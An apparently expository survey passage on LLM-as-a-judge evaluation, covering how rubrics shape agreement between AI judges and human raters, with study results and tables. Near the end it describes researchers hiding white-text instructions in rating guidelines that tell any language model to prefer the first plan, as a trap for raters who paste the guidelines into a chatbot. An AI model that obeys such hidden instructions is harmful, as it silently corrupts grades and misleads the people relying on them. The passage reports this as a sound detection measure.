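A rubric written by a model falls between general instructions and a suggestion. It contains no grade for the item, but its criteria come from the model. If it leaves out something important, such as allergies in a rubric for recipes, a judge and raters who follow it may miss the same problem.

The first stage of the study by Choi and colleagues is a partial test, because a list of topics determines what people can record, much as a rubric does. Two of the experts drew up topics from scratch. The other two started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed, and mostly merged or deleted topics instead of adding their own. They finished with 12 topics, compared with 27 for the pair who started from scratch.

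The gap between 12 and 27 topics exaggerates the effect on each person. Before each pair combined their lists, the experts with suggestions had 14 and 12 topics, and those without had 14 and 21. The pair without suggestions then kept every topic either had found, while the other pair shortened their combined list. With only two people in each condition, this could be a difference in how they liked to work.

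More tellingly, five of the 20 topics on the final list agreed by all four experts had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One was policing and surveillance, which came up in about 6% of the first set of interviews and which experts defended strongly in the discussion. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have added it. However, the experts who were given suggestions had also seen GPT-4's labels on each paragraph, so the study can't isolate the effect of the list.

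In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that a model should not propose the criteria. She writes that people reviewing a model's proposals tend to approve them without real scrutiny, which makes the evaluation circular. In her prototype, an expert first highlights passages or writes notes about what a good answer must contain. A model then rewrites each note as a question that an AI judge can check.

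Dietz's tool also shows the expert which answers the judge would match to each question, so the expert can reword the question. This could catch a badly worded criterion early. It could also lead experts to drop criteria that the judge handles poorly, which would still shape the rubric around the judge. Dietz argues for the design but does not test whether it reduces the model's influence.

### Reasons without a verdict

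Raters could also see a judge's reasons with the score removed. However, a reason such as "the second answer is more thorough" can still reveal the verdict. A plain observation, such as "the video says that DNA is copied in prophase", reveals less, because the rater can look it up and decide how much it matters.

Such observations could make raters more accurate by supplying facts they lack, as in the DNA case. But they would also draw raters' attention to the faults the judge found and away from those it missed. Raters might then agree with the judge more often, both when it is right and when it has missed a fault.

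The MT-Bench and *EduPanel* studies showed raters the reasons and the verdict together, so we can't tell how much each influenced them. Schroeder and colleagues gave no reasons, and their suggestions still had a large effect, so an answer alone can influence raters. Measuring what reasons add would take three groups of raters: one that sees nothing from the judge, one that sees its observations, and one that sees its observations and its score. The items would need independently established grades, and the judge would have to be wrong on some of them. If the raters who saw only observations corrected their own mistakes without adopting the judge's, showing observations would be safer than showing scores.

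## Experiments that change the AI judge's rubric and leave people alone

Many data sets already contain human grades, so researchers can rewrite an AI judge's instructions, run it again, and check whether it matches those grades more closely. The human grades were given before the experiment, so only the judge's can change. These experiments show how much a judge's grading depends on its instructions, which affects how much the same instructions could make people grade like the judge. In one of the broadest experiments, a full rubric raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human grades from 0.41 to 0.47, but just naming the quality to be graded raised it nearly as much.

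### More detailed instructions

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, used eight data sets in which people had scored texts on 34 qualities, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. They gave six models three increasingly detailed prompts. The first, generic prompt asked only for a rating of the response's quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second added the name of the quality, such as "logicality". The third added a full rubric from the data set's guidelines for human graders. The rubric for logicality defined the term as how far a story obeys common sense and described each score; a 1 meant a story "full of absurd things".

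| Correlation with human scores | Generic prompt | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The full rubric came from the human graders' guidelines, so only the last column shows judges with roughly the same instructions as people. Sharing those instructions raised the correlation by an average of about 0.05 over the generic prompt, but by less than 0.02 over just naming the quality. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with only the quality's name.

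The models had apparently learned in training roughly what people mean by words like "fluent". Murugadoss and colleagues also tried perplexity, which uses no grading instructions. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and fluent text tends to be easier to predict. Perplexity correlated with people's fluency scores at 0.43, while scores from models given the full rubric correlated at 0.31.

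If a judge grades almost the same way without its rubric, reading the rubric probably won't teach people much about how the judge grades. This is a good reason to doubt that shared instructions make people grade like the judge. But a rubric may also have little effect because it describes how the judge already grades, and people could still learn from it in that case. The definitions of offensiveness in the experiment by Li, Papay and Klinger may have been an example. A rubric written by the judge's own model seems especially likely to be one, because it may put the model's existing standards into words.

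In some cases, the rubric also made a much larger difference than it did on average. For stories in one data set, the models' average correlation with people rose from 0.19 with the generic prompt to 0.34 with the full rubric. For harmlessness, it rose from 0.49 to 0.93.

Instructions seem to matter more when they are written for the specific task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used a benchmark with handwritten criteria for each task. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with people from 0.67 to 0.59 when the judge also had a reference answer, and from 0.64 to 0.49 when it did not. The second drop is the fairer comparison with Murugadoss and colleagues, whose judges had no reference answers, and it is almost three times the effect they found for GPT-4 Turbo. But describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing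 all five, so much of the rubric was unnecessary.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that use software tools, found that small edits to the rubric, such as deleting an instruction to give full marks by default, could change a judge's agreement with the correct grades by one to five percentage points. Replacing the whole rubric with one sentence lowered agreement by about five to six points for the judge Qwen3-32B.

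### The same agreement with different grades

The rewording experiment by Subasic and colleagues showed that a judge's individual grades can change a good deal while its overall agreement with people stays about the same. Suppose a judge matches a rater on the first seven of ten pass-or-fail items, and after a change of prompt it matches the rater on the last seven. Agreement is 70% both times, but the judge has reversed its verdict on six items, the first three and the last three.

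In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) looked for such reversals by giving 25 judges two wordings of the same request. They also repeated each wording so they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording changed verdicts more than repetition did on all four tasks, and most when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The small effects Murugadoss and colleagues found therefore show that detailed instructions barely improved the judges' agreement with people, not that the judges ignored the instructions.

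The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with short, medium and long prompts, and measured both their accuracy and the kinds of mistakes they made. When the models rated how positive or negative a sentence was, their agreement with people was almost identical at every prompt length (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.96). When they rated toxicity, alpha rose from 0.91 with the short prompt to 0.94 with the long one.

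On another task, the judges saw a difficult question, its correct answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. They were about 96.5% accurate on average, or about 21 mistakes in 600 answers. The length of the prompt hardly affected their accuracy, but it changed which mistakes they made. Wrong answers that the judge passed made up 81% of the mistakes with the short prompt and only 52% with the long one. If the total stayed at 21, the number of wrong answers passed fell from 17 to 11, and the number of correct answers failed rose from 4 to 10. The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed.

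The choice of model affected strictness even more than the prompt did. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong pass, and every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a wrong fail. Both models received the same prompts, so a rater could not have learned from reading them whether either model was too lenient or too strict.

### What the rubric leaves open

A rubric often lists several criteria without explaining what to do when they conflict. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to get to campus. One answer describes two options and mentions their cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. If the rubric rewards all of these features, each answer satisfies two criteria that the other fails, and the winner depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

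Pan and colleagues tested whether judges would withhold a verdict when a rubric's criteria conflicted. They told six models without step-by-step reasoning which answer was better on each criterion, and instructed them not to choose a winner in those cases. The models still chose one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. When a model chose the same answer regardless of the order in which the answers appeared, it always chose the one that won on more criteria, although the instructions had banned majority voting.

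Models with reasoning on broke this rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but real rubrics rarely include such a rule. When Pan and colleagues left the trade-offs unspecified and showed full answers, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the trade-off behind its verdict in about 30% of 400 conflicts. A human rater given the same rubric also has to decide how to make those trade-offs, and may decide differently.

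People also apply the same criteria differently. Pan and colleagues looked at comparisons in which a person had scored two answers on several criteria and then chosen a favorite. When one answer scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, predicting that the person would choose it was wrong in only 0.6% of cases. When the researchers used other raters' average scores for the same answers, the prediction was wrong in 28.8%. The raters chose consistently with their own scores but disagreed about how well each answer met the criteria.

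Even when a rubric is clear, a judge may not follow it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues reversed the criterion for grading a chatbot's answer in medical conversations, so that an answer that had met it should now fail. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict on only 17% of the answers from one chatbot and 32% of those from another. Flipping a coin for each verdict would have changed about half. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them. Qwen2.5-7B is also much weaker than current judges.

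Newer models occasionally make similar mistakes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up entirely of questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. A careful person with the same rubric would probably have caught the error.

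### Rubrics edited for the judge alone

The rubric that works best for people doesn't always bring an AI judge's scores closest to theirs. Huynh and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score student essays on the same qualities that people had already scored. They started with the human graders' rubric and then edited it for the models. The table shows Kendall's tau between each model's scores and people's scores for word choice, on essays answering one of the three writing prompts.

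| Instructions for the judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, all qualities in one request | 0.439 | 0.527 |
| Original rubric, a separate request for each quality | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| Separate requests, with added context and three scored essays | 0.554 | 0.507 |

GPT-4o improved most on word choice, but the full set of edits gave it its highest agreement with people on all 13 combinations of quality and writing prompt. Llama benefited less. Adding context and examples to the separate requests raised its agreement on five of the 13 combinations, lowered it on seven and left one unchanged.

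Separate requests made a much bigger difference when the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a chatbot had followed instructions. GPT-4o's tau with people was 0.17 when it answered all the questions at once, and 0.46 when it answered them separately. When it answered them all at once, it tended to say "yes" to everything. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early opinion influences later answers, and note that the bias may affect people and models differently.

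However, an AI judge sometimes agrees with people more when it gets the same text they did. The original rubric for giving each essay in one set an overall score came with many scored examples and explanations. When the researchers cut these to three examples for the judge, GPT-4o's tau with people fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

The human grades were the same throughout, so the gains can't come from people imitating the judge. But the gains don't prove that the judge became more accurate, because the examples showed it how people had scored other essays. It could have learned their mistakes along with their standards, which would increase the covariance term in the agreement formula.

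GPT-4o also seemed to rank the essays fairly similarly whichever rubric it used. Huynh and colleagues compared the ranking of essays by a single overall score with their ranking by scores for separate qualities. When GPT-4o scored each quality in a separate request, its two rankings had a tau between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for people. Different people used the two rubrics, which would lower the human figure. But GPT-4o was also more consistent on the instruction-following task (0.64 compared with 0.53), where the same experts used both rubrics.

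### Judges that share a rubric

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) compares AI judges with one another rather than with people, and argues that most of their agreement comes from sharing a rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored responses to 100 writing tasks in four versions of the experiment. In the first, each judge recalled relevant knowledge about the task and then wrote its own rubric. In the second, all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), but each wrote its own scoring criteria under them. In the third, Claude wrote a full rubric for all three. In the fourth, the judges reused a fixed set of shared rubrics.

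The researchers ran this comparison on texts by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The study reports no correlations with Claude when Claude wrote the rubric, so only Gemini and GPT have results for every version.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1, all pairs | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and GPT | Qwen3-235B, all pairs | Qwen3-235B, Gemini and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
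| Five headings | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Full rubric by Claude | – | 0.61 | – | 0.65 |
| Fixed shared rubrics | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the two sets of texts, the correlation was about 0.24 when judges wrote their own rubrics and 0.62 when they shared the headings. Song and colleagues say that rubric structure therefore accounts for 62% of agreement, because (0.62 − 0.24) / 0.62 is about 0.62. This percentage is the relative drop in correlation, not the share of texts on which judges agreed or the share of their matching scores that were wrong. Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, and by that measure the rubric's share would be about 85%.

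Song and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that much of the agreement between judges is an illusion. They argue that judges with a standard rubric rely on the same superficial signs of quality, such as neat formatting and a confident tone. When each judge has to think about the task and choose its own criteria, the agreement disappears.

A simpler explanation for most of that drop is that judges with different rubrics are measuring different things. If one scores a horror story for its atmosphere of dread and another scores it for psychological ambiguity, a low correlation doesn't show that they would disagree about either quality. The results with Claude's rubric support this. Gemini and GPT correlated at 0.19 to 0.28 when each used its own rubric and at 0.61 to 0.65 when both used Claude's, even though Claude's criteria were also demanding and based on the same kind of task-specific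 knowledge.

The headings alone produced nearly all of this gain. For Gemini and GPT, replacing the five headings with Claude's full rubric changed the correlation by only +0.02 for one set of texts and −0.03 for the other. Murugadoss and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 Turbo, which needed to be given the name of a quality but improved very little when the definition was added. The results with the fixed shared rubrics are harder to explain. Gemini and GPT agreed much less with each other, while their agreement with Claude stayed high or rose.

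Judges that share a rubric can still make the same mistake. In one case, all three judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to an investment pitch for a Chinese tutoring company whose business the government had banned in 2021. When told to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT to 3.7, but Gemini gave 9.9. The case shows that the worry about superficial agreement is real, but it is only one example. The study had no human grades with which to estimate how common such errors are, and the low correlation between judges with different rubrics can't be used to estimate that either.

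### Clearer rubrics without closer agreement with people

Han and Kim tested whether making AI judges agree more with each other also brings their grades closer to people's. They used five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, split each rubric into short clauses. The researchers found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and Opus 5.5 rewrote them more clearly, sometimes adding examples. It never saw any human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

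The table shows the change from the original rubric, with 95% confidence intervals. The measure of agreement with people differs between data sets, so the figures in the last column can't be compared with one another.

| Data set | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), Kendall's tau |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003), F1 |
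| Everyday conversations | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023), Spearman's rho |

On news summaries, the judges clearly agreed more with one another, but their combined scores came no closer to the experts' scores. The interval is consistent with a small improvement of about 0.02 or a slightly larger decline. Rewriting random clauses did not have the same effect on agreement among the judges, so the increase came from choosing the disputed clauses to rewrite.

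On the other two data sets, the gain in alpha was below the minimum of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. The medical data set was a weak test because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of its items. Agreement with physicians appeared to decline on that data set, but the decline was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

On all three data sets, the judges agreed slightly more with people when Claude had rewritten the random clauses, which were the control, than when it had rewritten the disputed ones. The differences were small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that settling the judges' disputes helped.

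Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor has to choose one of several possible readings of an unclear clause without knowing which one the human graders used. For example, suppose a summary should contain "only important information", and judges disagree about whether a colorful quotation counts. If the editor rules that it doesn't, all five judges will mark down summaries that include one, even if the experts considered the quotations important. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models can agree with one another as much as people do while agreeing much less with people.

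### From models to people

None of these experiments showed the edited instructions to human raters, so we don't know how people would have responded. People may well depend on detailed instructions more than models do. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement among people, while a short definition did not. GPT-4 Turbo did hardly better with a full rubric than with only the name of the quality it was grading. A model may not need a definition of "coherent" if it has already learned a common meaning, but two people with different ideas of coherence may need one before they can agree.

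The agreement that Song and colleagues got from five headings may not carry over to people either. The AI judges had probably learned from much of the same text and could give "style" or "structure" similar meanings without further explanation. People also draw on their own experience and professional habits when they interpret such words. The biologists in *Tiny Moves* had the judge's exact prompt but interpreted its terms differently from the judge.

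The edits that help models could affect people differently. A model that receives a separate request for each quality doesn't see its earlier scores, but a person who has just given an essay a low score for organization remembers it when scoring word choice. In Huynh and colleagues' study, scored examples improved GPT-4o's agreement with people. In the creativity experiment by Laverghetta and colleagues, scored examples improved the models' ratings but hardly changed people's.

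Han and Kim's result suggests how a validation could go wrong if people received the clarified rubric too. The experts who scored the news summaries had used the original guidelines, so comparing their scores with the judges' could show that the judges had come no closer to the experts. New raters who followed the clarified rubric would probably mark down colorful quotations just as the judges do, and their agreement with the judges would hide the remaining difference between the judges and the experts.

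## Published studies in which people and the judge used the same rubric

In published validation studies where people and an AI judge used the same rubric, their agreement ranged from almost perfect to barely better than chance, so shared instructions alone are not enough to make people grade like the judge. Agreement was highest when grading was close to clerical. On harder tasks, people usually agreed more with one another than with the judge.

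Most of the evidence comes from researchers who needed a working judge for another purpose. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and had experts grade them against checklists. The exception is *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI judges themselves, using answers in Indian languages.

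The table uses several measures of agreement, so its last two columns can be compared only within a row. A dash means the comparison used one rater per item or the raters' majority vote.

| Study and question | What people and judge shared | How grades were kept apart | Sample | Between people | Between people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: is a data-analysis answer correct? | The judge's instructions | Raters did not see the judge's score or reasons | 450 answers | – | κ 0.86 |
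| Dobrowolska and colleagues: is a planted error still there? | The judge's exact prompt | Raters saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's | 20 texts | α 0.90 | α 0.90 and 1.00 |
| Dobrowolska and colleagues: does a text contain a known biological step? | The judge's exact prompt | As above | 27 steps | α 0.63–0.93 | α 0.35–0.70 |
| Huang and colleagues, first check: does a reply break a rule? | The rule | Two people labeled each reply independently | 90 replies | κ 0.76 | κ 0.71 |
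| Huang and colleagues, second check | The judge's rubric text | Two people labeled each reply | 180 replies | κ 0.73 | κ 0.65 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*: how does a model respond to a challenge? | The codebook | The second expert saw neither the first expert's labels nor the judge's | 320 replies for the judge, 100 for the second expert | κ 0.58 | κ 0.67 |
| Goel and colleagues: does a plan meet a requirement? | Checklist items and a strict pass rule | Raters' materials contained no grades from a judge | 100 research goals, two plans each | – | κ 0.10–0.25 |
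| Mukherjee and colleagues: how good is an answer? | At least the names of the qualities | Human grades came from an earlier benchmark | 1,182 answers | r 0.36–0.47 | r 0.21–0.42 |

### One prompt, two readings

The two biologists in *Tiny Moves* used the judge's exact prompt and did not see its labels, so their study is the cleanest case in the table. For each of the 27 steps, they and the judge (GPT-4o) decided whether a text had the right starting molecules, products, direction and type of reaction. The experts agreed with each other more than with GPT-4o on all four. The gap was widest for the starting molecules and narrowest for the type of reaction, where alpha was 0.76 between the experts and 0.70 and 0.62 with GPT-4o.

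The prompt helps explain why the experts and GPT-4o disagreed about molecular complexes and protein families. It required a text to name molecules specifically, for example as part of the appropriate complex. The experts enforced this requirement for complexes but not for protein families, and GPT-4o did the reverse. For protein families, the experts accepted one member as a stand-in for a well-known general process.

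However, the 27 steps came from only five biological pathways, so a few recurring disagreements could account for much of the gap.

### The same rubric with three judges

Huang and colleagues wrote rules for how chatbots should behave socially, such as disclosing that they are AI and not claiming to have a body or a childhood. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply broke a given rule. To check its judgments, the researchers recruited three pairs of people, and each pair labeled 30 replies.

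Two people gave the same label to 88.9% of the replies, while Claude and a person matched on 86.7%. Four more matches in Claude's 180 comparisons would have made the rates equal. Differences between individual raters were much larger. Claude's kappa was 0.77 with one member of the first pair and 0.43 with the other, who labeled the same 30 replies.

For a second check, six people labeled 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, using the rubric text given to Claude. The researchers compared these labels with those from Claude and two other judges given the same rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The table shows the results overall and for four of the nine rules.

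| What the reply must not do | Agreement between people | Claude and people | Gemini and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent personal experiences | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Imitate human speech habits | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Flatter the user unprompted | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Use tactics to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

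Overall kappa with the human labels was 0.65 for Claude, 0.59 for Gemini and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. The human labels were the same in every comparison, so these differences come entirely from the judges. No rater could have matched all three judges, however well they knew the rubric, because the judges applied it differently. On the rule about prolonging conversations, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79% of the replies in the main evaluation and Claude in 49%.

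The flattery row is the most informative. Two people agreed on 18 of the 20 replies, so they had a fairly consistent idea of how much praise is too much. None of the judges applied the same standard, even with the same text. Twenty replies is a small sample for any one rule, but all three judges fell at least 20 percentage points short of the agreement between the two people.

Claude may have had an advantage over the other judges because the researchers kept revising the rubrics until its verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. They warn that other judges may interpret the wording differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini did as well as Claude in the first check, with a kappa of 0.72.

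### Strict instructions and lenient experts

The weakest agreement in the first table comes from a task with a detailed checklist. Goel and colleagues used a model to extract research goals from published machine learning papers, each with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. One goal was to improve the documentation that AI systems read when they use software tools, and one of its requirements was that the method work without manual intervention. Twenty-five experts graded plans for 100 goals, three per goal.

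The experts' instructions were to be strict and to fail a plan on any requirement where it had a relevant weakness. Three AI judges followed a similar rule. They checked the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, on faults such as vagueness and needless cost, and passed it only if they found no violation.

The experts still passed far more of the requirements than the judges did. They passed 74% for plans by the original model and 80% for plans by the trained one. In the table, ranges cover the two sets of plans, and the last column shows agreement about which of two plans was better overall.

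| Judge | Share passed when most experts passed | Share passed when most experts failed | Kappa on requirements | Kappa on the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 9–11% | 0.17–0.25 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31–34% | 2–4% | 0.13–0.16 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 22–29% | 2–5% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The judges' grades on requirements were related to the experts', even though the low kappas make them look almost random. Each judge was at least four times as likely to pass a requirement that most experts had passed as one that most had failed. The judges and experts partly agreed on which parts of a plan were weaker, but the judges were much stricter about what passed.

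The experts mostly accepted the checklist, rating 84% of its items as at least necessary for a good plan. Goel and colleagues suggest that people and judges treated partly met requirements differently. The grading procedure may also have contributed, because a judge had to consider seven kinds of fault for every requirement, while an expert only had to enter yes or no. The researchers had found, while preparing the grader for training, that asking it to list weaknesses first made it stricter.

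The experts chose the better plan before they saw the checklist, and their instructions told them not to change that choice afterward. Among the judges, GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the experts most on this comparison and least on the individual requirements. This may be because grading a requirement depends on how strict the grader is, while choosing between two plans does not. The checklist therefore did not bring the experts' grades especially close to GPT-5 Thinking's, even though its choices between plans matched theirs most.

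### Judges that agree with one another

Mukherjee and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with each other on two subjective qualities about as much as people agreed with each other, but the judges agreed much less with people. The main comparison used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had graded every answer, and then five AI judges graded them: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

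Task quality was the only criterion with verifiable requirements. The researchers classed the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective. The table shows average correlations between pairs of graders.

| Quality | Between judges | Between people | Between a judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
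| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |

On the subjective qualities, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. Careless grading alone would not produce that pattern, so the judges' grades had something in common that people's grades lacked. On a second set of questions, about community health, the researchers describe judges rewarding medically complete answers, while people gave more weight to whether care was affordable and whether the answer was reassuring.

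The researchers class hallucinations as subjective, which is debatable because people can often look up whether a statement is true. Task quality is the only checkable criterion in the study, and people's grades for it correlated at only 0.47, so grading it took more than routine checking. The contrast between 88% and 58–66% fits the wider pattern of closer agreement on objective tasks, but one criterion isn't enough to establish that pattern as a rule.

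The gap also varied between languages. Averaged over the three qualities, the correlation between judges exceeded the correlation between judges and people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

It is less certain how closely the instructions matched. The judges' prompt covered the same three qualities that the people had graded, but it also told the judges not to browse the web and to reply in a computer-readable format. The people had graded the answers for an earlier benchmark and may have read different definitions of those qualities. The study is good evidence that judges can agree with each other and still grade differently from people, but weaker evidence about what happens when both read identical text.

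### Giving the judge and the person the same target

The comparison is fair only if the judge and the person are measured against the same reference. Huang and colleagues met this condition by comparing individuals throughout. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* did not, because it compared its judge with the average of three raters, which is easier to match than any single rater.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose raters use the scale equally widely, each pair of them correlates at ρ, and the judge correlates at r with each rater. The judge's correlation with the average of k raters is then:

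r / √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

For task quality, r is 0.418, ρ is 0.474 and there are three raters. The formula gives 0.418 / 0.806 = 0.519, which matches what Mukherjee and colleagues measured. The judges' grades are the same in both calculations, so the rise from 0.418 to 0.519 does not mean that they grade any better. However, comparing 0.519 with the 0.474 between people would make the judges seem to outperform a human rater.

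To remove the advantage, the researchers set aside one rater at a time and averaged the other two. They then compared both the rater they had set aside and each judge with that average. They reported the results as angles, where 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. Converted back to correlations, they are approximately:

| Quality | Person set aside | One judge | Average of five judges |
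|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hallucinations | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

With the same target, a typical judge did worse than a person on all three qualities. The average of five judges did better than one person on task quality, but not on the other two. The researchers extrapolated the trend and concluded that no number of similar judges would match a person on the subjective qualities. On hallucinations, though, the projected limit is about 0.43, so close to the person's 0.44 that another sample could easily change the conclusion. The last column also favors the judges, as the researchers acknowledge, because it compares the average of five judges with one person.

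### Using the same items

People and the judge also have to grade the same items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, an AI judge labeled how chatbots responded when a user challenged their answer. One set of labels recorded whether the chatbot maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Agreement with the first expert, measured by kappa, was 0.52 for the judge and 0.54 for the second expert. The researchers concluded that much of the difficulty came from the fine distinctions between labels rather than from the judge.

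However, the 0.52 comes from 320 replies and the 0.54 from only 100 of them. On those 100, the experts gave the same label to 69, and the judge matched their shared label on just 44.9% of these, or 31 replies. On the other 31, where the experts disagreed, the judge could match at most one of them. Its average agreement with an expert on the 100 replies was therefore 46.5% at best:

(31 × 2 + 31 × 1) / 200 = 0.465

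The two experts agreed on 69% of the same replies. The published kappas make the judge look about as reliable as a second expert, but it did much worse on the replies where the two can be compared directly.

Most of the disagreement was about degree. When the researchers combined "maintained" with "softened" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched 85.2% of the experts' shared labels. It usually identified whether a chatbot had given up its claim, but it did not separate maintained claims from softened ones the way the experts did, even though it had the same codebook. The experts agreed with each other fairly often on that distinction.

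On the other three sets of labels, such as whether the chatbot deferred to an outside authority, the judge matched between 84% and 96% of the labels that both experts agreed on. Its overall kappa with the first expert was 0.67, higher than the second expert's 0.58. That comparison has the same flaw, so it doesn't show that the judge was better than a second person.

### Why the rubric's effect remains unknown

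None of these validations included raters who graded the same items without the rubric, so we can't tell from them whether the rubric brought people closer to the judge. In the second EUDAIMONIA check, people who had the rubric text reached a kappa of 0.65 with Claude. Without it, they might have reached only 0.40, or they might still have reached 0.65. The 40% overlap with GPT-4 in the control group of Schroeder and colleagues leaves the same question open. Only a crossed experiment, which varies the raters' and the judge's instructions separately, could answer it.

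Comparing studies doesn't help either. The raters in LongDS-Bench and the experts who graded research plans both had detailed rules, but their agreement with the judges differed greatly. Checking a number against a stored answer is much easier than deciding whether a research plan has a weakness, and this difference in difficulty could hide any effect of the instructions.

Researchers also choose the wording partly by how the judge responds to it. When a judge misapplies a rubric, they rewrite the rubric, so raters receive a text selected because this particular judge applies it well. That is sensible for building a judge, but it makes high agreement less surprising. The problem is more serious if researchers measure agreement on the same items they used for rewriting, because they may have fitted the prompt to those items. Huang and colleagues drew new replies for their second check, which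 offers some protection.

Raters who helped write the rubric, like Nakamura and colleagues, also know what they meant by it. This can lower their agreement with a judge that has only the text. It can also raise agreement if they adjusted the judge until its grades looked right to them.

Published figures probably overstate how well judges generally agree with people. A researcher who finds poor agreement can change the prompt, switch to another model or abandon the judge, and readers may never learn about the first attempt. Even when researchers report weak results, readers may notice only the better figure. Goel and colleagues report a kappa of 0.30 for overall preferences in the main text but put the lower kappas for individual requirements in an appendix.

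Human raters may use a language model to produce their grades. In a pilot for the research-plan study, Goel and colleagues caught one rater using a language model. They then hid instructions in white text in the rating guidelines, including one that told any language model to prefer the first plan, so that the grades could expose a rater who pasted the guidelines into a chatbot. Sharing a judge's prompt with raters makes this kind of cheating easier, because the prompt is already written for a model. If nobody notices the cheating, the validation compares one model's grades with another's.

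## Rater instructions in the data that train models

People and an AI judge can grade alike without being given the same instructions, because developers may have trained the judge on the choices of raters who followed those instructions. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI instructed raters and trained a model to predict their choices. The model was given no written criteria, but it still matched the raters it had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as they matched each other.

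### From instructions to a judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Raters wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
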